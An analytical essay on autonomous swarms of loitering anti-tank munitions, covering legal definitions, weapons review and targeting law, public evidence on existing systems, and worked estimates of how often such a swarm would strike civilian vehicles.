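# Autonomous swarms of loitering anti-tank drones: feasibility, law, human control and ethics

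## The weapon, the people who must judge it, and the terms they need

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can wait over an area before it strikes, and that destroys itself in the attack. It falls between a cruise missile, which flies fast to a place fixed before launch and has little ability to linger there, and a reusable combat drone, which can linger for hours but costs too much to crash. A loitering munition is cheap enough to lose and carries sensors to search for its target.

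The first loitering munitions date from the 1980s and targeted air-defence radars. Radar crews had begun switching on only for short periods, and a munition already circling could dive as soon as a signal appeared. Since the 2000s armies have bought loitering munitions for many other jobs, and some models fit in a soldier's backpack. With most models, an operator watches through the munition's camera over a radio link, picks the target, and can still redirect the munition or call off the attack in flight.

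Several loitering munitions in the air at once form a swarm only if they exchange information and each one's behaviour changes as a result. For example, if one munition begins an attack on a tank, another that was heading for the same tank goes back to searching. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, defines a swarm as a system of robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". The 1,218 drones that drew pictures in the sky at the 2018 Winter Olympics do not meet this definition, because an outside computer commanded each one and they did not coordinate with one another. Experts disagree about how many machines a swarm needs, with some accepting two and others wanting at least 40.

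A swarm can also leave the choice of target to a person. In an example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, an operator decides what to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm then selects which of its members will carry out the attack, based on distance and payload. The term "swarm" therefore describes how the machines work together, not whether a person chose the target, which is what most of the legal argument is about.

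### Who chooses the target

Suppose a munition's camera picks up a long, low vehicle with a turret at the edge of a wood. In an operator-approved strike, a person views the image and decides whether the vehicle is a tank and whether to attack it. The munition may steer itself over the last stretch, but a person chose that vehicle. In a supervised strike, the munition classifies the vehicle and starts the attack by itself, while a person watches and can stop it. In an unsupervised autonomous strike, the munition classifies and attacks the vehicle without anyone seeing the image or being able to intervene.

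People in the field often describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. According to Outlook India (2026), these are not agreed legal categories, and the actual degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it, and whether an operator can intervene before the strike. People also disagree about how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop, a separate dispute usually discussed under the term "meaningful human control".

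Lawyers and diplomats most often start from the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". To "engage" a target means to apply force to it.

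After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement or sound. When the measurements match a stored target profile, the weapon strikes. The profile is a set of sensor features that forms what the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* calls "a generalized approximation of a type of target". For a tank, it might combine an outline, a heat pattern and a speed. A match produces a declaration, which is the weapon's classification of an object as a target, whether right or wrong. The person who activated the weapon has therefore not chosen the object it will hit, and probably will not know beforehand which object that is, or exactly where and when the weapon will strike.

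The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it covers landmines and the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles. It excludes software that only advises a human decision-maker, and weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already picked.

Governments and scholars have proposed many other definitions. The US Department of Defense's, quoted in full in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is close to the ICRC's and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The ICRC also counts supervised defensive guns as autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think this common view is too broad for most purposes because it groups very different machines together. They would keep something like it as a base and add terms to suit each purpose.

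Narrower definitions have a worse fault in that they can exclude weapons that destroy targets unaided. British doctrine from 2017, since replaced, reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons. Under that definition, a munition that only compares shapes with a profile would not be autonomous.

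States have been working on a common text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Lundgren and Wood report that the agreed wording covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An anti-tank weapon meets the loss-of-life condition because tanks have crews.

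Another United Nations transcript records the experts' understanding that this wording covers a system that determines for itself which objects to attack within a class of targets. A commander's choice of "tanks" as the target would therefore not take a system outside the wording. The experts distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation.

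None of this is yet binding law. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. For now, anyone who has to judge such a weapon must apply the general law of armed conflict.

### The example swarm

The example swarm is invented. It represents no real product, and its figures come from no trial.

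Twelve loitering munitions search 60 square kilometres, roughly the land area of Manhattan, for up to 30 minutes and attack whatever they classify as a tank. Nobody approves the strikes or can recall the munitions after launch. The area holds ten enemy tanks and 200 civilian vehicles.

Only one vehicle in 21 is a tank, so the outcome depends heavily on the weapon's false-positive rate, the share of the non-targets it examines that it wrongly declares to be targets. There are also more munitions than tanks, so even if every munition worked perfectly and each tank took only one hit, two munitions would still be in the air searching for something that matches the profile after every tank had been hit.

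The swarm has five parts. A separate approval stands behind each of them, and each approval was for a particular use.

| Part | Approved use | Use in the example swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Armed munition | Striking targets that an operator has chosen | Striking targets that no person has chosen |
| Recognition software | Advising an operator on what a vehicle is | Producing the declaration that sets off a strike |
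| Navigation without satellites | Finding the way when satellite signals fail | Keeping each munition on its search with no operator to guide it |
| Data link | Sharing video | Passing declarations and tasks between munitions |
| Task-sharing software | Dividing up reconnaissance work | Dividing up the search and assigning attacks |

None of the five components, in its approved use, is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. An operator chooses the munition's target, and the recognition software only aids a human decision. The ICRC gives navigation as an example of autonomy that does not make a weapon autonomous. The data link and the task-sharing software apply no force. But if the five are combined and the operator is removed, the resulting system meets the definition.

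The change is clearest in the recognition software. Suppose it labels a tractor as a tank. In the approved arrangement, an operator looking at the picture has a chance to reject the label, but the swarm attacks the tractor without that check. The software and its error rate may be identical in both cases, but whoever approved the software accepted that error rate because an operator would be there to catch mistakes.

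The integrator is the company or branch of the armed forces that joins the parts, and it may not have designed any of them. But the weapon that a state would field is the combination, and states have used similar language. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. On that view, valid approvals of five separate parts do not amount to approval of the whole weapon.

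### The reviewer, the commander and the court

Three sets of people have to judge the swarm, at different times and with different information.

The reviewer is the official who examines a weapon before the armed forces field it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states that are party to the treaty to carry out this weapons review. The review must determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The reviewer has test results and an account of how the force expects to use the weapon, but doesn't know the particular battlefield where it will be used. The ICRC concludes that a reviewer can make this determination only if the weapon is understandable and predictable enough to anticipate what it will do in normal or expected use.

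A commander has to decide only whether this launch is lawful at this place and time. The commander may know the ground well, including the 200 civilian vehicles, but has to rely on other people's tests for how the swarm behaves. Since nobody will approve the individual strikes, the commander must make the legal judgement before launch. The ICRC holds that this judgement must cover every strike that could follow, whatever triggers it. For the example swarm, that means any strike within the 60 square kilometres and the 30 minutes.

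After a strike, an investigator or court must decide whether anyone broke the law and who is responsible, perhaps from a burnt-out civilian car and the remains of a munition. Recklessness matters so much because nobody involved may well have wanted to hit a civilian. It means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk of harm, though legal systems define it differently. The ICRC's paper expressly excludes accountability, so the investigator or court needs other sources of law.

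One judge's answer does not bind the other two. A weapon that passes review can still be unlawful to launch when the road through the search area is full of refugees. A lawful launch can kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. The integrator is not one of the three judges, although its choices affect all three questions.

### The targeting rules, and why tanks are the favourable case

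The commander's question depends on three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. The reviewer also needs these rules, because a weapon that nobody could use without breaking them would fail review.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time.

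The proportionality rule forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what could be expected when the commander ordered the attack, so the actual outcome alone neither proves nor excuses a breach.

The principle of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify targets and choosing means of attack that minimize civilian harm. If attackers learn that the target is a civilian object, or that civilian harm would be excessive, they must do everything feasible to halt the attack.

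The first of these rules is about as easy as it can be for a machine to follow when the target is a tank, because a tank is a military objective by nature. A hotel becomes one by use when troops move in, and may stop being one when they leave. A civilian truck that an army has taken over to carry soldiers counts only while it is used that way. A weapon working from a fixed profile has no good way to follow such changes. A tank that is a lawful target at launch will very probably still be one half an hour later, but this isn't certain, because the second half of the definition requires that destroying it offer a military advantage, and destroying a burnt-out wreck offers none.

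Tanks also look unlike most civilian objects. The ICRC contrasts a weapon set to detect an enemy submarine's signature with one set to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but the second could easily hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The tank case is closer to the submarine case because few civilian vehicles have tracks, a turret and a long gun, although a tracked excavator resembles a tank more than a car does.

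In a working paper for the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The example swarm, aimed only at tanks, would respect that limit. The ICRC also wants such weapons restricted to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and the swarm would break that limit.

The choice of tanks as the target therefore makes the weapon easier to justify. If the swarm cannot be justified against tanks, it is hard to see how a similar one could be justified against trucks or soldiers on foot. But showing that it is justified against tanks would not show that it is justified against those other targets.

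## Establishing what such a swarm can do today

The reviewer, the commander and the court need to know what the example swarm could do before they can judge it. Press reports of "autonomous" drones are a poor guide, because journalists and officials use the word for very different machines. In June 2026, for example, Ukraine's defence minister announced that Ukrainian interceptors were already shooting down Russian attack drones autonomously. Censor.NET reported in *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* that the system automates 95% of the interception, but an operator still selects the target and gives the command to strike. The system is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

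The example swarm must search 60 square kilometres, recognise ten tanks among 210 vehicles, divide the tanks between the munitions, strike them, and check the result so that no munition goes to a tank that another has already destroyed. The evidence for each of these functions may come from combat, from a trial, or only from a manufacturer. A trial can be better evidence than combat because people on a test range can count every attempt, including the failures. In war, the side that launched a weapon has little reason to publish its failures, and it may never learn which targets the weapon flew past.

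### Earlier weapons that found tanks by themselves

Weapons that pick out armoured vehicles without an operator predate the current interest in AI. In the 1980s NATO planners expected Warsaw Pact tanks to far outnumber their own, and manufacturers offered them containers full of small sensor-fuzed submunitions. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, describes one such design, Damocles. Each submunition came down on a parachute, spinning so its infrared sensor could search for targets, and fired at the top of any vehicle in view. American forces used sensor-fuzed submunitions against Iraqi armour in 2003.

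A submunition like this does very little searching. It looks only at the ground beneath it for the short time it takes to fall, so the people who release it must already have a good idea of where the tanks are. (Whether the treaty on cluster munitions restricts such weapons is a matter for the weapons review.)

Brimstone, a British missile that entered service in 2005, goes further. The Royal Air Force wanted to attack armour without flying over the air defences protecting it, so it required a completely autonomous weapon. Before launch, the aircrew enter a search area. The missile flies there, scans the ground with radar, compares what it detects with a stored library of targets, and attacks something that matches. The crew can set it to ignore everything before a certain point, so that it passes safely over friendly troops, and to destroy itself at a chosen distance. According to Think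 Defence, the missile can distinguish a tank from a truck, a building or a tree. When used this way, Brimstone fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Brimstone's best-known trial measured how reliably the missile reached a vehicle that a person had picked, not how often it would find the right vehicle by itself. In October 2005, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets on a range in California. The targets included T-72 and M60 tanks, and aircrew had designated them by eye or with a thermal camera. Later firings, in preparation for use on Apache helicopters, included the fully autonomous mode against tanks and pickup trucks. Think Defence reports that these firings met the defence ministry's objectives, but gives no hit rate.

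Within a few years of Brimstone's arrival, the RAF wanted an operator back in control. Strict rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan meant it needed a small precision weapon guided by a person, and it also needed to hit buildings and other unarmoured targets. In 2007 the ministry ordered a version with an added laser seeker, which steers the missile towards a spot of laser light that a person keeps on the target. This version flew its first operational sortie in December 2008. The original radar mode remained available. So the RAF added an operator because it was no longer preparing to fight columns of Soviet-made tanks, not because autonomous attack had failed technically.

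The autonomous radar version had its first combat use in Libya on 15 September 2011. Two Tornado aircraft fired 22 missiles, including one salvo of 12, at government armour near Sebha. Think Defence also reports that a salvo destroyed eight vehicles there that month, apparently in the same attack.

This is probably the public case closest to the example swarm, because the attackers launched twelve munitions at armoured vehicles and radar seekers picked out the individual targets. But it still differs greatly from the swarm. The attackers fired at a concentration of armour they already knew about, which is closer to what the UN experts described as attacking a specific group than to searching an area for any tank. The missile also flies at up to 1.8 times the speed of sound, so it cannot wait over an area for half an hour.

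An American project from the same period, begun by the US military and Lockheed Martin in 1998, was meant to do this. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a jet-powered loitering munition that would search for up to 30 minutes, cover 86 square kilometres, and use a laser sensor to compare the three-dimensional shape of objects with stored shapes. On those figures, one LOCAAS could cover a larger area than the twelve munitions in the example swarm have to cover together.

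But these were design figures, and the programme was cancelled after about $150 million of spending. The reasons are not well documented. Armed forces drop projects over money and changes in doctrine as well as over failed tests, so the cancellation doesn't show that the search failed. Because the programme was cancelled, LOCAAS has no combat record to show whether it worked.

### Searching without an operator

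Most of the recent evidence on drones that work without an operator comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Jamming a control link does not affect drones that operate without one. The most detailed public case is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, described in a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

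About six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that operators had launched them at the station, but the drones had no radio link back. As they approached, one drone's software selected what to hit, most likely the station's propane containers. The Insider reports that this drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. It struck a wall and exploded close to people who were sheltering, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

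Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, explains why Ukrainian specialists believe that no person chose the final target. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. Inside drones of this type, the specialists found a Jetson Orin, a small consumer computer made by the American company Nvidia. Officials said its contents were not encrypted, so the specialists could read the stored terrain images, which could keep the drone on course, and the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

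The missing antennas alone do not prove that the drone selected its own target. A drone without one could simply be following a preset route, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are first victims") notes. The claim depends mainly on the code, and the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' account of what the code contained. The American reporters saw two wrecked drones and photographed the computer in each, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told the American newspaper that this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she made this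 conditional on the findings being confirmed.

Most of the coverage describes the drone as fully autonomous, but Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist writing in DT Next, calls it "partial autonomy" because operators picked the general area and software selected only the final point of impact. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition under either description, because software chose the object.

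McAuliffe's point matters a lot for the search function, however. The Russian operators knew where the petrol station was. The drone had to reach it and then pick out a stationary object on a site not much bigger than a car park. The example swarm would have to find ten vehicles that could be anywhere in 60 square kilometres, some of them moving and others probably under trees or nets. The Zaporizhzhia attack supports the claim that a cheap drone can find its way to a chosen neighbourhood without an operator, although the drone hit the wrong building.

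Evidence about another Russian drone, the V2U, supports the same conclusion. McAuliffe reports that Russia fielded it in early 2025, that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer and AI software in recovered examples, and that variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. She concludes that operators had no control over those variants after launch. That inference is reasonable, but the missing hardware doesn't show how large an area the V2U searches or how often it finds anything. Rzeczpospolita reports that Russia has been testing the V2U around Zaporizhzhia too, and that the targets there included petrol stations and fuel dispensers as well as military sites. Apart from any military targets that were moving, these are again fixed objects whose positions an attacker can look up.

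A Ukrainian claim comes closer to the example. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the London *Times* that his country had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* ("Russian AI drones choose their own target"). He said that the drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. "Military equipment" could include tanks, and vehicles parked across a peninsula would be hard to find. But Fedorov is a politician who had been promoting the technology, and his statement gave no figures for the number of launches, the area searched or the number of misses.

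### Recognising a tank

Ukrainian soldiers already get some help from recognition software. A May 2026 New York Times report, carried in translation in *Настъпват роботите-убийци* ("The killer robots are coming") on the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, found that the use of AI in Ukraine's weapons was still at an early stage. It was most useful for recognising targets, such as helping a drone pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest. This is close to the approved use of the recognition software in the example swarm, with a person checking the picture.

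It's much harder to find evidence of how well such software does when nobody looks at the picture. The code from the Zaporizhzhia drones would show which objects the programmers wanted them to attack, but not how often the drones confused those objects with others. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system to the newspaper as a pre-programmed tool that had learned to follow particular objects in virtual reality. If so, its makers may have had little idea of how it would perform over a real city. The three deaths don't show how well it recognised targets either, because the drone may have correctly recognised the propane containers and seems to have killed people by failing to fly around a building.

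The false-positive rate measures only part of the danger, which a reviewer could easily overlook. A munition can correctly identify a tank and still clip a roof on the way to it.

A Ukrainian test from 2024 has attracted attention as perhaps the first time a machine selected and killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report of the test by Matthew Sparkes. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting.

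Two months later, the same journal published a more cautious account. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and describes drones that cut their communications link and used onboard AI to search for targets. It adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't. McAuliffe mentions reports that the quadcopters were pre-programmed, in which case they may not have selected targets at all.

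Even if everything in Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it is little evidence that drones can recognise tanks. A drone told to destroy everything it meets only has to detect that something is there, not tell a tank from a tractor. A commander may accept that on a stretch of front with no civilians left, but the example area has 200 civilian vehicles.

Brimstone therefore still provides some of the best evidence for automatic recognition of tanks, since its makers built it to make this distinction and the RAF used it in war. None of these cases has produced a public false-positive rate, so anyone estimating the danger the example swarm would pose to the 200 civilian vehicles has to assume one.

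### Dividing the targets

If all twelve munitions detect the same tank first, they may all dive at it, and the other nine tanks will survive. Dividing the targets among the munitions prevents this. It also makes the group a swarm, at least if the munitions do it by exchanging information.

Ukrainian forces have used software from a local company, Swarmer, to do something like this in combat. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical mission. A reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position, and two drones with explosives follow. The drones' software then coordinates which one attacks and when. If one drone drops out, another takes over its task. Missions usually involve three to eight drones, and the company has tested the system with up to 25.

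Twelve munitions would therefore be more than Ukrainian forces have reportedly used in these missions and fewer than Swarmer has tested. The number matters because each added drone adds to the data the drones must exchange. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, early missions had problems when the drones overloaded their network by sending each other too much information.

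The operator of a Swarmer mission selects the area to attack, then authorises the attack once the drones have identified a target. Swarmer says that a human must authorise any strike. The targets have included troops, trenches, equipment and infrastructure. Coordinating several drones to attack a trench in turn is simpler than dividing ten moving tanks among them while the number of tanks they detect keeps changing.

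These missions still seem to be rare. SAN reports that Swarmer's products were field-tested in more than 10,000 missions, but the figure for coordinated groups comes from one officer, who said his unit had used them more than a hundred times in a year. At three drones per mission, that is around 300 drones, or about 0.02% of the more than 1.5 million that Ukraine produced the year before. Other units may have flown more of these missions, but they would have to fly a great many before swarming became a normal way to fight.

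A trial in Florida involved several strikes at once. Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 one operator used software from the company Auterion to direct three drones at three separate targets, destroying all three. The drones carried warheads for piercing heavy armour, and personnel from several branches of the US armed forces watched. The operator defined the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, collision avoidance and the final approach. Auterion announced the result itself, and three strikes are a very small sample. Because a person had set the objectives, with one target per drone, the software did not have to work out how many targets there were.

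In January 2026, China's state broadcaster showed a single soldier controlling a far larger swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones, with software that lets them plan their own flight paths when an enemy jams them. According to Hindustan Times, nobody has independently verified this. Even if the claim is true, being able to plan flight paths does not mean the drones can assign targets.

Brimstone is again the example for tanks, but sources disagree about how the missiles divide up their targets. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that the missiles "communicate between each other" to avoid doubling up on targets. Think Defence describes a simpler arrangement, in which each missile in an area attack works from a different set of targets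 because of its position, its number and the order of release. If Think Defence is right, the missiles divide the targets without communicating, so a salvo of twelve is not a swarm. That arrangement would be a problem for the example swarm, because an order fixed at launch cannot account for tanks moving or munitions being lost over 30 minutes.

### Striking

There is more evidence for guiding a drone into a vehicle than for any other function. In Ukraine, an operator usually finds and designates the target, and software takes over for the last seconds of flight. Both sides now do this routinely. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its communications link in November 2025 and still struck a Russian tank that a human had selected beforehand.

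In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed group that develops military technology, ran a larger comparison of drones from seven companies. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

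Two hits out of three is a fairly loose standard. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has about a 78% chance. Six passes out of seven suggest that this kind of guidance generally works, but they don't establish that any of the six products hits nine times out of ten.

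The ministry's scenario also had a single kind of target, and the published description mentions no civilian vehicles or decoys. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* ("The drone itself finds and destroys the target", 2026) describes a test that begins with a lock on a vehicle after a short flight. Despite the headline, the test did not require the drones to search a district. Brave1 told RBC-Ukraine that soldiers will decide when to use the function on a mission.

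The ministry says that hits with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of the year and September. Its announcement did not include the starting number, so the increase shows that the practice is spreading but not how widespread or accurate it is. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its guidance module raises hit rates two- to fivefold. This is a sales claim, and the benefit would depend heavily on the hit rate without the module.

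A tank may also keep fighting after a strike that would wreck a truck, and the September tests used a lightly armoured vehicle. The first section's assumption that one hit is enough was a simplification. The example swarm has twelve munitions for ten tanks, so it runs short if three or more tanks need a second hit. Even the two spares are of little use unless the swarm can detect which tanks are still working.

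### Checking the result

With most drones in Ukraine, people check the results of a strike. The pilot watches the video feed until impact, and a second drone can film what happened. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, argues in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (July 2026) that groups of drones will still need battle damage assessment, ideally with high-definition video. He adds that these video links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres unless another drone or a ground station relays the signal, although newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more.

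Nobody watches the example swarm's video, and a munition that has struck cannot inspect the result, so a nearby munition would have to do it. It would need to recognise that a tank has been destroyed, which is a different task from recognising a tank. A tank with a disabled engine and no crew can look intact from above, and thick smoke can hide one that can still fire.

No system in this section has been publicly shown to make this check without a person. Swarmer's drones can pass on a task when one of them becomes inoperable, but that involves checking the state of the drone rather than the target. A swarm could use a cruder rule and cross a tank off the list as soon as a munition dives at it, but it would then leave alone any tank that survived the hit. Without even that rule, the munitions could keep striking a burning wreck, which still has a turret and gives off plenty of heat.

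### Whether anyone has joined the functions

No publicly known system combines all five functions against tanks without a person approving the strikes. Brimstone comes closest on search, recognition and strike, but it flies to an area where the crew expects to find armour, does not loiter, and does not check results. Swarmer has shown that drones can divide up work in combat, with an operator authorising the attack. The Zaporizhzhia drones flew several at a time and probably selected their own targets. However, they sent no radio signals, so they had no evident way of exchanging information, and there is no sign that they were a swarm.

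It may be difficult to combine what these last two cases achieved. The Russian drones were hard to jam because they did not communicate, which the drones in a swarm have to do. The Decoder reports that direct links between the drones make Swarmer's groups less vulnerable to jamming, but such links can still fail. If they fail in the example swarm, each munition will go on searching and striking without knowing what the others have done.

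Small weaknesses also compound when one function depends on another. Suppose that for any given tank, search, recognition, division and strike each work 90% of the time, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all four work is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Without second attempts, the swarm would hit an average of between six and seven of the ten tanks, but a reviewer who looked at each function separately would see a 90% success rate. Real failures would not be independent. Fog, for example, would interfere with both search and recognition.

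The 2026 war with Iran does not change this assessment. Small Wars Journal calls it a case of AI-assisted targeting and says that in current American practice a human still has authority over the final decision to attack.

Tollast's article is the best recent statement of the sceptical view. He thinks "single operator, multi-platform" describes today's technology better than "swarm" does. Live-weapon trials have demonstrated swarms "to an extent", but nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, and a Ukrainian specialist told him that the combat swarm was still "the holy grail". He considers even Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack with 117 partly autonomous drones on Russian bombers, only "swarm-like". An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, similarly found that fully autonomous warfare "remains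 an aspiration".

Tollast argues that the dream of a fully autonomous swarm distracts from the more modest things that groups of drones can already do, but he doesn't conclude that armies should ignore the idea. He recalls a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems, whereas 100 drones are possible today.

This seems right as a description of what forces have fielded, but it should only partly reassure a reviewer. Most of the example swarm's functions exist somewhere in a cruder or more supervised form, and an integrator could try to combine them before anyone has shown that the result works. A swarm that finds only half the tanks, and cannot tell which of them it has destroyed, could still be useful to a desperate army, and it would still be dangerous to people driving through the area.

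The table below gives the best public evidence for each function. The confidence ratings are judgements about the example swarm working without an operator, not about the named systems in the conditions their makers built them for.

| Function | Best public evidence | Kind of evidence | Confidence for the example swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 60 square kilometres | Brimstone's search of a preset area; LOCAAS's planned 86 square kilometres | Combat use near known armour; design figures for the wide search | Low, especially for hidden or moving tanks |
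| Recognise tanks | Brimstone's stored target library; the code from the Zaporizhzhia drones, which concerned other targets | Combat use, with no public false-positive rate | Moderate for tanks in the open; low for telling them reliably from everything else |
| Divide the targets | Swarmer's groups of three to eight drones; Auterion's three drones and three targets | Combat and a company's trial, both with human authorisation | Moderate while the data link works |
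| Strike | Brimstone's 30 hits from 31 shots; six of seven makers passing Ukraine's September 2026 tests | Trials, and routine combat use against targets that people chose | High for hitting a vehicle; moderate for destroying a tank |
| Check the result | People watching video | No public demonstration without a person | Very low |

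## Estimating how often it would attack the wrong vehicle

Any false-positive rate for the example swarm is an assumption, but working through a few is useful because rates that sound small can mean that half the strikes are on the wrong vehicle.

Suppose a manufacturer describes its recognition software as 95% accurate. Accuracy normally means the share of all objects, tanks and non-tanks together, that the software labels correctly. In the example area, software that labelled all 210 vehicles "not a tank" would be right about 200 of them, making it 95.2% accurate even though it would never find a tank. Software that declared nine of the ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles to be tanks would be right about 199, making it 94.8% accurate. Their accuracy figures are almost the same, but the first would never attack anything and more than half of the second's declarations would be wrong.

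### From error rates to strikes

The share of strikes aimed at the wrong vehicle depends on the false-positive rate, the detection rate and the base rate. The detection rate is the share of tanks that the weapon identifies as tanks when it examines them. The base rate is the share of all vehicles in the area that are tanks, here just under 5%. Testers can measure the detection and false-positive rates, but the base rate depends on where and when the commander launches.

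If the swarm detects 90% of tanks and examines every vehicle once, it identifies nine of the ten tanks. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also misidentifies two of the 200 civilian vehicles as tanks. Twelve munitions are enough to attack all 11 vehicles, so two of the 11 strikes (18%) hit civilian vehicles.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the swarm makes the same nine correct declarations and ten wrong ones, which leaves it with 19 declared vehicles and only twelve munitions. If the munitions reach these vehicles in random order, about six of the twelve strikes hit civilian vehicles.

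The outcome depends heavily on which vehicles the munitions meet first. If the tanks are under trees and the cars are on the road, the munitions may meet all the cars first, in which case ten strikes hit civilian vehicles and two hit tanks. If they meet all the tanks first, nine strikes hit tanks and three hit civilian vehicles.

The share of declarations that are wrong is (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*], where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. If the tanks drive away before the swarm arrives, *b* is zero and every declaration is wrong, however good the software is. The swarm would attack ten civilian vehicles at the 5% false-positive rate, or two at the 1% rate, and no tanks. A commander relying on reconnaissance several hours old could easily cause this without any fault in the weapon.

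### What the calculation leaves out

These figures are averages. If errors are independent, at the 1% rate about 13% of launches would produce no wrong declarations, and about 5% would produce five or more. The calculation counts vehicles rather than people, so a bus counts the same as a car with one driver. It also assumes that each munition hits what it aims at, but the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently missed its target.

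Assuming that the swarm examines every vehicle once probably understates the number of wrong declarations. On the design figures for LOCAAS, the cancelled American munition, twelve such weapons could cover 60 square kilometres about 17 times in half an hour. If the munitions examine each vehicle only three times and any single declaration triggers a strike, then with independent errors at the 5% rate, a civilian vehicle's chance of being wrongly declared a target rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The number of wrongly declared vehicles rises from ten to about 29.

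The swarm could avoid this by keeping a record of vehicles it has already cleared. That works for a parked car, but a white van on the road is hard to match to one that another munition cleared ten minutes earlier.

### Letting the munitions vote

Extra looks can also reduce mistakes if the swarm combines their results before it attacks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms whose members vote on a common answer. An integrator could require three munitions to examine each vehicle and allow a strike only if at least two classify it as a tank.

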